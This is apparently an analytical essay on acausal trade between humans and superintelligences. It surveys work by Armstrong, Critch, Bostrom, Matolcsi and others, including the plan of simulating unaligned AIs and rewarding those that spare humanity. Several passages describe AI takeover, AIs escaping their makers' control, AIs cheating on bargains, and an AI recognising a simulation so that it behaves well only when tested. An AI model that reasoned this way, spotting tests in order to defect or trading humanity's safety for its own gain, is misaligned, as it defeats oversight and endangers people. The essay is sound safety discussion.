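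Suppose that 40% of superintelligences give to her if she does a certain favour, and 30% give to her if she doesn't. Doing the favour is worth 0.4 × 3 − 1 = 0.2, and not doing it is worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. The first group alone would make the favour worthwhile, but the second group cancels most of its effect, so she does better by not doing it. If she had no idea which demand was more common, she would have no reason to do the favour. She needs some reason to think that one demand is much more common than its opposite.

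### The double decrease

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, analysed such trades in a series of posts in 2017. In his model, each agent is in a separate room and can do favours only there. The agents never meet, and each exists only with some probability.

The gift in the donation game has a fixed size, whereas Armstrong's agents choose how much to give. Giving gets harder as the favour grows, since an agent that has already raised the other's utility by *x* gives up *x* of its own utility for each further unit. When both agents are certain to exist, each raises the other's utility by 1, because beyond that point the giver would lose more than the recipient would gain. Each gives up ½ in total and receives 1, so each gains ½ overall.

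Now suppose that each agent thinks the other exists with probability *q*. Each gives until the loss from another unit would reach *q*, so it gives *q* in total and loses *q*²/2. It expects to receive *q* × *q*, which leaves a gain of *q*²/2. If *q* is 0.5, the gain is 0.125, a quarter of what it was under certainty. Armstrong calls this the *double decrease*. The partner is half as likely to exist, and if it exists it gives half as much, because it has the same doubts. Doubts about whether a partner would cheat have the same effect. If a human and a superintelligence each thought the other had a 40% chance of being a suitable partner, they would get only 16% of the full gain.

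The double decrease disappears if the agents act on a deal they would have made before knowing which of them would exist. Two agents equally likely to exist would then each give the full 1, however small *q* is. But an agent that does exist gives up ½ under this deal and expects only *q* back, so it loses if *q* is below ½. Armstrong thinks an existing agent has no reason to honour such a deal, since it can no longer benefit from insurance against never existing. Some agents might also join a trade only if they themselves stand to gain, which he expects would make the double decrease worse.

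Adding a third agent that is certain to exist doubles everybody's gain, from ½ to 1. Gains then grow in proportion to the number of partners, or faster if one act can serve several partners at once. In Armstrong's example, one agent likes staples and another likes green things, so making green staples pleases both with almost no extra effort.

### Barriers to trade

Armstrong found many obstacles that could prevent trade with a class of agents. Some agents want opposite things, and others have goals that no stranger can help with. For example, an agent that wants every computer in its network to know the names of all the others gains nothing from computers it will never be connected to. An agent that cares about the average quality of something might be harmed by extra copies. Agents may also disagree about what a fair exchange is. Those with the broadest idea of fairness can join the most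 trades but will probably gain less from each. Agents' expectations may also differ, and the agents you would most like to trade with might consider agents like you too rare to bother with.

The barrier that matters most for a human facing a superintelligence is that distant agents can't know if you are unusual. As Armstrong points out, they have only a statistical picture of you, based on such things as how often life evolves. He imagines a species whose members share the same goals and put one member in charge of everything. By coincidence, this ruler's way of making decisions has no connection with the others'. The ruler can refuse to give anything, because distant agents have already decided how to treat the species without foreseeing this. The species can't plan to exploit the loophole, because distant agents could expect a species that would do so to cheat.

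A superintelligence could likewise be a cheat in a population of keepers because of a fluke in its training, and humans would then give to it as if it were a keeper. Armstrong adds that if every agent is unusual enough, there may be no acausal trade.

He had expected the subject to depend on subtle points of theory, but concluded that most of the issues were practical. There might be so many possible partners that a lot of trade happens despite the barriers, although he warns that estimates of what these partners are like are mostly guesses. But having many possible partners doesn't help a human in the donation game as it stands, because giving is worthwhile if more than a third of superintelligences are keepers, whether there are ten of them or a trillion. More partners would help only if a single sacrifice could bring benefits from many of them.

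### Critch's acausal normalcy

Critch's *Acausal normalcy* (2023) proposes trading with a class of agents, because Critch thinks one-to-one deals are inefficient. A civilisation that makes paperclips for one partner can expect a reward only from partners that like paperclips. It would do better to work out what many civilisations value and produce that, so that all of them have a reason to reward it.

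Suppose there are ten kinds of superintelligence, and each has a 5% chance of existing and reciprocating. A human gives up 1 unit of value to do a favour and gains 3 from each kind that reciprocates. If only one kind values the favour, its expected value to the human is 0.05 × 3 − 1 = −0.85. If all ten value it and each would reward it separately, the expected value is 10 × 0.05 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. Few material gifts are like this, because matter turned into paperclips for one kind can't be used for what another kind wants. Conduct is a better candidate, because many distant observers could approve of the same act of restraint without having to divide it among themselves.

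But shared favours encourage free riding. If one of the ten kinds stops reciprocating, the favour is still worth 0.35 to the human, so she still does it and that kind benefits without giving anything back. She would stop only once four of the ten had stopped reciprocating. Each kind therefore has little reason to reciprocate unless its choice is linked to the others' choices.

Critch thinks that civilisations can also influence what everyone comes to value or tolerate. They can agree on norms and refuse certain kinds of trade, as countries do with embargoes. He therefore prefers to speak of an acausal society with its own norms. An agent discovers a norm by asking whether others who are asking the same question would support it, and supports it if they would. Critch compares this seemingly circular reasoning to Payor's Lemma, in which a similar loop leads to a six-line proof. He thinks moral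 philosophers have long been doing something roughly like this.

Critch's main candidates are norms about respecting boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. He contrasts a rule against entering someone's home without permission, which seems deeper, with a rule that people should follow each season's fashions. In a reply to a reader, he explains that a boundary exists whatever anyone thinks of it, so it is easy to imagine many others reflecting on the same norm. On a cosmic scale, the norm might require aliens to get humanity's consent before visiting Earth. These norms resemble ordinary decency, perhaps because people's everyday norms came from the same kind of reflection.

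Critch puts off arguing for boundaries in detail, so the list is more of a conjecture than a result. Readers asked why civilisations wouldn't merge their goals instead. Critch answers that a merger itself requires norms about boundaries, because someone has to decide how much weight each party gets and what to do about parties that exaggerate their preferences. Readers also asked whether most members of this society might be AIs that escaped their makers' control, which is harder to answer. If most members are AIs whose makers failed to give them the intended goals, human moral philosophy may be a poor guide to what they would agree on. Critch doesn't expect AIs to discover and obey these norms automatically.

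### Bostrom's cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) gives similar advice for different reasons. The *cosmic host* is whoever has the most influence at the largest scale, which might be advanced civilisations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists and that its members may have norms. These norms might arise because the members became alike as they developed, or because they coordinate by predicting each other and choosing accordingly.

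The host can use acausal trade to influence places it doesn't control, and these trades can involve third parties. For example, one superintelligence might want humans to follow a norm because it expects a second superintelligence to predict how humans act and to treat the first one better if they follow it. A human who follows the norm could then be part of a trade between two parties she knows nothing about.

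Bostrom gives moral reasons for compliance as well as self-interested ones. For example, if everyone else in a sleeping compartment wants the window open, you may have reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it. He recommends humility and suggests that "game theory may be morally suspect". Critch wants humans to help decide the norms and to reject any they dislike. Bostrom also allows newcomers some influence, but thinks it isn't for them to decide how much. The host might give each civilisation one vote, or give one vote per joule of energy.

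*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) objects that this argument depends on many assumptions. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some recognisable sense, able to coordinate, and interested in what happens far away. Their preferences must give others a reason to comply, and somebody must be able to discover those preferences. The more varied the host's members are, the fewer norms could apply to them all. If they are very different, they may predict each other too poorly to support any norms without contact.

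The same essay distinguishes norms, which last because several parties expect each other to comply and can respond if one doesn't, from domination, where a rule holds only because a stronger party can easily impose it. Superintelligences of similar strength might well have norms for dealing with each other. It is less clear that these norms would cover humans, who can't do anything about a superintelligence that breaks them.

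### A contract simpler than either party

Commenters on LessWrong, including one under *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, have suggested a way to coordinate that requires even less knowledge of the partner. Both parties would defer to a *contract*, a small program that decides some narrow part of what each of them does. Laws and moral principles work a little like this, since they guide many people in the same way without determining everything a person does.

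In the donation game, it might work as follows.

1. The human and the superintelligence each think about how strangers could coordinate, and both arrive at the same short contract.
2. Each decides to let the contract determine whether it gives.
3. The contract considers the whole range of agents that might be following it, and concludes that they should give to each other.
4. Both parties work out this conclusion and give, and each gets 2.

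The superintelligence may be unimaginably complicated, but the contract isn't, and it gives the same output whoever runs it, so neither party has to simulate the other. The contract only has to account for what both parties already know about each other, even if that is very little.

In one discussion, a sceptic asked how anyone could know that a huge, messy superintelligence would follow the contract rather than let people waste resources on it. The reply was that nobody needs to know this about any particular agent. The contract could work like an assurance contract, which takes effect only when enough people have signed, whoever they are. A contract for the donation game could have its followers give only if more than a third of superintelligences also follow it.

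The sceptic found this too abstract and suggested looking at large agents while they were still small. A young AI might be simple enough for a human to see it commit to repaying favours once it was powerful enough to check who had done them. But the AI would have to commit while it was still likely to choose badly. And a human can't observe a distant AI at any stage, so she would still have to estimate how many AIs make such commitments.

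### Does it matter what one superintelligence does?

A human might learn what superintelligences want from a statistical estimate, a cosmic norm or a shared contract. She can't learn from any of these whether the superintelligence that benefits from her gift will give anything back. Because she treats those that would reciprocate the same as those that would cheat, they all have the usual reason to cheat, and she should refuse to trade.

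This conclusion doesn't follow if many superintelligences decide by the same reasoning. Suppose half of them do, and another tenth are keepers for reasons of their own. If the shared reasoning leads that half to reciprocate, 60% of superintelligences are keepers and the human should give. If it leads them to cheat, only 10% are keepers and she should refuse. Suppose she predicts correctly 70% of the time whether it leads them to reciprocate or cheat. Then, if the superintelligences in that half are updateless, they do better to reciprocate, as the single one did in the previous section.

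This requires them to reason like each other, and her to understand their shared argument well enough to see where it leads. Unlike evidential cooperation in large worlds, it doesn't require her to reason as they do. Even if the remaining 40% all cheat her, she still gains 0.8 on average by giving. This seems to be the best case for dealing with a class. It depends on advanced minds converging, which Bostrom considers possible but nobody has shown.

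Superintelligences that decide alike could also keep most of the gains from trade. If they were the whole population and knew that she gave whenever more than a third of them reciprocated, each could reciprocate with 35% probability. Her expected payoff would then be 0.05, and each of theirs would be 2.65. She could instead refuse to give unless the chance of a return was at least 80%. If they foresaw this and met her demand, her expected payoff would be 1.4 and each of theirs would be 2.2.

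Another reply is that other superintelligences might enforce a norm by checking whether a superintelligence keeps its side of a trade with a human. Suppose a superintelligence gains 2 from trading with another superintelligence and saves 1 by cheating a human. Cheating leaves it worse off on average if there is more than a 50% chance that its partner would foresee this and call off their trade. The human then doesn't need to be able to tell which superintelligences would cheat. The norm would have to protect only humans who give their side of the trade, because if superintelligences had to give to every human, a human could give nothing and still receive. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* suggests a similar rule, which counts as cooperators those who honestly try to work out the norms and follow them, and automatically excludes anyone who tries to exploit them.

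However, the partner would lose 2 of its own by calling off the trade. Soares doubted that many powerful agents would make that sacrifice for humans. They also wouldn't need to treat the cheating as a warning if the cheat kept its bargains with agents like them, as in his password story. Superintelligences have more reason to support a norm of repaying weaker parties if they expect to deal with something stronger than themselves one day.

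A human would need to know that such a norm exists and that it covers creatures as weak as she is. Because this is a fact about superintelligences in general, she wouldn't have to learn it separately for each one. But Bostrom notes that, unless the host communicates with us, our only evidence of its moral views may be our own thinking about morality.

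## Can the modelling be left to a more capable successor?

People who can't tell whether a superintelligence would keep a bargain may be able to leave that judgment to a more capable successor. If humanity builds an aligned superintelligence, meaning one with the goals its makers intended, it could examine other AIs far more thoroughly than anybody can today. Today's humans would then only have to promise that their successors will reward AIs that behave well.

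### A promise to a rogue AI

Rolf Nelson suggested such a promise in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. In one of the two possible futures he imagined, people build a friendly AI. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to calculate some number to 400 decimal places, and which is about to turn the Earth into computer hardware to do so.

Nelson proposed announcing beforehand that, in the good future, people would have the friendly AI create a copy of the rogue AI, with the goals and observations it would have had in the bad future. They would switch the copy off before it finished its calculation if it set out to destroy humanity, but let it finish if it made itself friendly instead. A real rogue AI that had read the announcement on the internet couldn't be sure it wasn't the copy, so it would have a reason to spare people.

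Nelson soon reduced what humans had to work out further. He posted his "Open Promise" that November on the blog where *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) later appeared. In it, people pledge to keep whichever promise a future AI judges to be the best they could have made, without needing to know its wording. The promise only has to be worth making, ethically acceptable, and achievable with about a hundred-thousandth of their future resources.

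The philosopher Adam Elga had discussed a human version in 2004. In it, Dr. Evil learns that he may be a duplicate of the real Dr. Evil, and that the duplicate's makers will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender, though he wasn't entirely comfortable with this. Nelson doubted that Elga would really give in. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* briefly mentions the AI version, "anthropic capture", in which an AI suspects that it is in a simulation and tries to behave as its simulators would like.

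### Ten planets for one

The most detailed proposal is in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024). It relies more on rewards than on threats, and goes roughly as follows.

1. Humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and settles a large part of the universe.
2. These successors run many simulations of civilisations that are about to build advanced AI. If computer simulations aren't convincing enough, they use real planets with fake stars overhead.
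3. In some of these worlds an unaligned AI takes over, and the successors watch what it does.
4. The AI passes if it stops anyone from building a dangerous rival, otherwise leaves people alone, and rewrites its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. The successors then reveal themselves and give it ten planets.
5. The AI fails if it harms people, or if it starts investigating whether its world is real before it has committed itself. The successors stop it, and the most it can hope for is a computer to run on.

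An unaligned AI that takes over a real world faces the same choice without knowing that the world is real. Sparing humanity loses it one planet if the world is real and gains it ten if the world is a simulation. If it assigns probability *s* to being in a simulation, its expected gain from sparing humanity is 10*s* − (1 − *s*) planets, which is positive if *s* is more than 1/11, or about 9%. At even odds, the expected gain is 4.5 planets.

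That probability depends on how often humans succeed and how many simulations they run. Suppose humans succeed in 1% of the branches of a quantum multiverse and an unaligned AI takes over in the rest. If the successors run one simulation in each successful branch, an AI that has taken over has a 1% chance of being in a simulation, which isn't enough. If they run ten, the chance is about 9.2%, which is just enough.

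Soares objects that the number of simulations is irrelevant to an AI that cares about the outside world. Such an AI would compare the planets it gains and loses across all branches. In this example, that comparison gives the same answer as counting simulations. Successors who run ten simulations give the AI 100 planets in 1% of branches, an average of 1 planet per branch. The AI gives up one planet in the other 99%, an average of 0.99. Matolcsi agrees that this kind of AI would be just as happy with a single simulation and a bigger reward. He would still run many, because he isn't confident that the first AI to take over will reason this way.

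Despite the title, Matolcsi says there is no trick, and that humans in lucky branches would be giving up planets to save humans in unlucky ones. Giving up ten planets for one is a bad trade for anyone who values every planet equally, but it makes sense for people who care much more about humanity's survival in another branch than about ten extra planets in a branch where they already have billions.

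If the payoffs are those of the donation game and only one party can give in each branch, the AI gains overall when humans succeed in more than a quarter of branches. Humans gain overall when they succeed in fewer than three quarters.

### What is left to model

This plan leaves the hardest judgment to someone better able to make it. Soares's human had to decide about her boxed AI before seeing what it would do, whereas Matolcsi's successors reward the AI only after it has acted. Their own superintelligence checks whether the commitment binds the AI and anything it later builds, so they could be very good at telling AIs that keep their commitments from those that cheat, even though today's humans know almost nothing about either.

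However, the successors inspect only the AIs in their simulations. They never see the AI that takes over a real world in another branch, and it behaves like the simulated ones only because it can't tell whether it is simulated. It has to commit early because, once it grew more capable, it might find out that its world was real and have no reason to spare anyone. If it has already rewritten its code to keep its side of the trade, it will do so even after it becomes sure that it isn't in a simulation.

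The AI has to predict what its simulators would reward. Matolcsi thinks this is a fairly ordinary prediction problem for a system that has already learned which actions people approve of. He also asks for little, which makes the prediction easier. Soares's human had to specify how an AI should use half the universe on her behalf, whereas Matolcsi mainly wants it to leave people alone. He would give the AI ten planets for that, with deductions for anyone it killed during its takeover, and up to ten more for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants didn't object to. If the AI preserved only a small population, or only copies of people's minds, he would give it two.

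An AI that wants only to survive, or to finish one large task, might agree to much more because it has little use for a whole universe. Matolcsi would guarantee the survival of any such AI that handed its world over to a new AI aligned with humans. An AI that only spared humanity would have a 50% chance of survival, and one that didn't cooperate would have at most 25%. Suppose an AI thinks it is equally likely to be in a simulation, where these odds apply, or in the real world, where it is sure to survive. Its survival is then almost certain if it hands over power, 75% likely if it only spares humanity, and at most 62.5% likely if it doesn't cooperate.

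### Would the AI fall for it?

An AI that could recognise a simulation would have no reason to behave well in reality. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that recognising one would be easy. Reality contains an explanation of how the AI came to exist, and far more computing power than it takes to run the AI. If a superintelligence made a clever stock trade, people might respond with a billion trades within a day, which its developers couldn't plausibly fake.

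These are good arguments against the plan the supplement discusses, in which today's developers would train an AI in a series of ever larger simulations. They are weaker against successors who have a superintelligence and much of a universe to work with. Matolcsi suggests that the successors could interfere with the AI's senses or even its thinking. If the AI were on a real planet with a fake sky, real people could also respond to its trades.

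The supplement also argues that an AI that suspects it is in a simulation has no particular reason to think the simulators want it to be kind to humans. Some alien simulators might want it to kill them. Matolcsi replies that the people most likely to simulate Earth just before the arrival of advanced AI are Earth's own descendants. This reply doesn't require them to be the only simulators. Suppose an AI sees a 15% chance that its simulators will give it ten planets for sparing humanity, a 5% chance that they will give it ten for doing the opposite, and an 80% chance that its world is real, in which case sparing humanity means giving up one planet. Sparing humanity is still slightly better, with an expected gain of 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2 planets.

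One commenter on Matolcsi's post pointed out that unaligned AIs could use the same strategy. After winning, an AI could run simulations that reward young AIs for ignoring humans, and if AIs usually win, they will have more universes to do this in. Matolcsi answered that these AIs would have to offer more than humanity. Some people would give up many planets to save one inhabited Earth, but an AI that values all planets equally wouldn't give up several to save one for itself.

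Some AIs might ignore every argument of this kind. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* observes that simulation arguments never change what people do, and other powerful minds might be the same. An AI might also have a policy of ignoring coercion. Soares thinks an AI that cares about the experiences of each of its copies would see the plan as a threat, because the simulated copies that refuse to cooperate would have bad experiences, and nobody would create them if such threats didn't work. Matolcsi partly agrees, so he wants every simulated AI to end up glad to exist, whether or not it cooperated. He wants the same for any people in the simulations, and would prefer actors to real inhabitants.

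### How often would humans succeed?

Even a successful humanity can't pay enough if it exists in too few branches. Soares points out that a 20% chance of success is different from success in 20% of branches. People may be unsure how hard it is to align an AI, but the difficulty could be the same in every branch, so almost all branches starting from today would end the same way. If humanity were 75 lucky quantum events away from success, each with even odds, the successful branches would have a weight of about 2⁻⁷⁵, or 1 in 4 × 10²². He estimated that even if survivors in those branches gave up everything they owned, they would struggle to buy one star for humanity in the branches where it failed.

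Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are that bad, and he thinks the branches could have split off before today. A branch that split off 200 years ago could still contain a civilisation like ours, whose people would make the same promise for the same reasons. Soares sees a trade-off between recent and early splits. Survivors in branches that split off recently would care most about the people they were saving, but there might be very few such branches. If the split was long ago, there would be more survivors, but they would have many more doomed populations to think about.

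Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argued that small accidents must make much more difference than 2⁻⁷⁵. If Soares's own work makes an AI takeover less likely by just one in ten billion, then a few tiny physical events decades ago could have changed humanity's chances by that much, because they determined whether his parents had him or a different child. This is a strong reply if the branches have decades to diverge. Soares agreed that 75 events would very likely be enough over 50 years. He said he had meant 2⁻⁷⁵ as the point at which survivors would have too little to trade for a star, not as his estimate of the odds. He still thought that people who could already see an AI's factories advancing on them had almost no surviving counterparts.

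How common success has to be also depends on what the AI gives up. It could lose much more than one planet, because using the whole Earth as its first factory could let it start expanding sooner. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. Allowing for aliens who might claim some of it first, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million. To make up for a loss of that size, humans who succeeded in one branch in a thousand would have to give the AI about a hundred-thousandth of each universe they controlled. If they succeeded in fewer than one branch in a hundred million, even giving it everything wouldn't be enough.

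One commenter added that a year of delay would give somebody time to build a rival AI. Even an AI that accepts the deal might kill a great many people while taking over, because a reward of a few planets is negligible next to a better chance of winning a universe. Matolcsi agrees that his plan offers little protection against this.

### Would the successors know what to pay?

Soares also doubted that survivors could work out what to offer. One unaligned AI might want paperclips while another might want giant gold obelisks, and the survivors would never have encountered the one that killed their counterparts.

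Matolcsi answers that the successors don't have to identify the real AI. They can simulate the development of AI many times and see what kinds of AI result. If 1% of real unaligned AIs want paperclips, about 1% of the simulated ones will too, and the successors can reward those with planets to turn into paperclips. A paperclip maximizer is then just as likely to be in a simulation as any other AI, however many kinds there are.

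Soares at first objected that the successors would waste most of their effort on AIs that could have existed but never did. He withdrew the objection after a private discussion with Matolcsi. An AI has reason to accept the deal as long as it can't predict any difference between the goals of the AIs that really arise and the goals of those that successors simulate, so the successors don't need to find its exact branch.

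This is considerably better than having to understand one particular superintelligence. It works for AIs that civilisations like ours tend to build, because the successors can study them by repeating the process that produced them. But they might find it much harder to reproduce an AI built by creatures unlike any they had met.

### An insurance policy for civilisations

Some people compare the arrangement to insurance. Civilisations that don't yet know whether they will align their AI all adopt a policy of helping those that fail. The premiums are the rewards that successful civilisations give to AIs that spare their makers. Greenblatt suggested that alien civilisations could belong to the same pool, and guessed that evolved creatures might control about half of all resources. Even if they controlled only a thousandth, he thought they could persuade AIs to avoid the worst killing without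 giving up much.

Soares expects the premiums to be high because failures are correlated. An insurer can cover houses against fire because they rarely all burn at once, but it would struggle if one flood could damage them all. If aligning an AI is too hard for one civilisation, it may be too hard for most. He also suggests that distant members might find it easier to simulate the people who died than to offer their killers something in exchange for sparing them.

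It's also doubtful that this help would be a trade. Soares noted that people who say they would rescue aliens from an unaligned AI don't usually limit this to aliens who would have done the same for them. Such rescuers are benefactors, and nothing today's humans promise affects what they do. He compared humans who claim credit for such a rescue to a child who sees a fireman carry a woman out of a burning building and thinks he would have done it too if he were bigger. Matolcsi replied that the comparison fails if the rescuers are versions of people alive today, because their decisions to help are strongly linked to what people decide now. Soares later accepted that some aliens might help because of an agreement, but he still thought that others with purposes of their own would have at least as much influence on what happened.

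*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) proposes a way to include civilisations that always fail. Suppose aligning an AI is so difficult that unaligned AIs take over in every branch, and an AI can prove this. It would then seem to have nothing to gain by sparing anyone. But powerful simulators could edit an AI's mind so that it found false mathematical arguments convincing. An AI aware of this couldn't fully trust its proof, so it might set aside a tiny part of its universe for weaker creatures, in case somebody was testing how it treated them.

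The main difficulty, Matolcsi points out in the comments, is that such an AI has very little idea who the simulators are or what they want. They might want it to protect humans, or octopuses, or rocks. In an ordinary simulation it could guess that simple or natural preferences are more likely, but here that guess, too, relies on reasoning the simulators may have tampered with. The proposal's originator replies that the universe is big enough for the AI to be kind to all weaker agents. Matolcsi doubts that the AI could be confident even about what counts as an agent. He would start with branches that split off recently, such as when ChatGPT came out, and extend the trade to stranger worlds later if possible.

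### Why would the successors pay?

Successors who are safe have to keep a promise that humans made while afraid. Soares expects the successors to have better uses for their planets. One large flourishing universe might be worth more than twice as much as two half-sized ones, since people can do more together than apart. Another commenter noted that if the successors simply wanted more people living on Earths, they could create them in their own universe.

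But they wouldn't all have to contribute. If the eight billion people now alive divided the universe equally, 80 of them would own one part in a hundred million. That would cover the largest loss from a one-year delay that Matolcsi considers likely. Offering the AI a profit would take somewhat more than 80 people, and more still if humans succeeded in fewer than half of all branches. Even so, a small minority could contribute everything needed if the rest didn't stop them.

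Nelson called the remaining problem a "credibility gap". Successors might feel no obligation to keep a promise that people made before they had to give anything up, or might keep it in a convenient way that helped nobody. Matolcsi worried that his own future self, with his friends all safe, would no longer think that one planet in another branch was worth ten of his own, so he wanted to make a binding commitment.

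Wei Dai, who helped originate updateless decision theory, replied that nothing people do today could bind their future selves. A child might vow to spend all his future wealth on comic books and action figures, but the adult will ignore the vow. Matolcsi countered that the adult might well agree if the child had asked for only one hundred-millionth of that wealth. Dai wasn't convinced, because today's rich people soon run out of good ways to spend money on themselves, while future utilitarians might have a use for every planet. Buck Shlegeris thought people shouldn't commit themselves even if they could. He found acausal trade potentially frightening, and recommended promising only to think carefully about the plan later and to carry it out if it still seemed good. Greenblatt thought a commitment was unnecessary except under fairly narrow assumptions.

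The AI doesn't need much confidence in the promise. Suppose that humans succeed in half of all branches, and that those who keep the promise run one simulation each. If they offer ten planets, sparing humanity is worthwhile for the AI as long as it thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that successors will keep the promise. If the AI is more doubtful, successors can offer more planets or run more simulations. But they will be more tempted to break a promise that takes more resources to keep, so they can't raise the offer indefinitely.

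By the time the successors decide, they know which branch they are in and that they will get nothing in return for their planets. Like a superintelligence that already knows whether a human has given, they have a reason to keep their side of the trade only if they are updateless or feel bound for some other reason. The plan therefore doesn't remove the need to model a more capable agent. The AI has to predict humanity's successors, and today's humans have to judge whether those successors will honour a promise that no longer benefits them. Today's humans at least know more about their own successors than about an alien superintelligence, and they have some influence over what those successors will be like.

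### What does the weaker party have to offer?

People whose world an AI has taken over have very little that it would trade for. In Matolcsi's plan, somebody else compensates the AI on their behalf. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers what people in this position could achieve on their own. In his model, a superintelligence needs zinc to make paperclips, humans own the zinc, and the superintelligence can either buy it or steal it.

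If humans can punish theft without losing too much themselves, the superintelligence buys the zinc. If they can't, but can flee to a rival superintelligence, it takes only part of the zinc so that they will stay. Even a superintelligence with no rivals may leave people some of their zinc, since those who lose everything have no reason to produce more. Suppose it could steal 10 units now and 1 unit in every later period, or take 5 in every period. By Thompson's formula, it does better to take 5 each time if it values the next period's zinc at least 56% as much as this period's. Thompson expects a machine without a natural lifespan to be patient enough to choose this.

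In the worst case, the superintelligence can deal with humans only once and has no interest in their future. Thompson suggests that humans could produce just enough to live on and offer more only if it pays in advance, since it can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet. Both sides gain if it is patient enough to wait for delivery, and otherwise it ignores them.

These results require much less modelling than an acausal trade, because humans can see what the superintelligence has done and respond to it. But they depend on human labour being worth having. Thompson argues that a superintelligence might leave zinc production to people even if it were better at it, and save its own computing power for harder problems. That is plausible only if it can't build simple machines that produce more zinc than people would from the same land and energy. He also admits that a patient superintelligence might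 enslave humans, and feed and educate them only as far as this increased what it could take from them.

A distant superintelligence can't collect zinc produced by humans, so humans can benefit it only by using their own part of the universe as it would like. At present they control almost none of that part. Their successors might have whole galaxies to offer, but they couldn't test a mature superintelligence in the way Matolcsi proposes, because it would no longer be easy to fool. They would need other evidence that it reciprocates.
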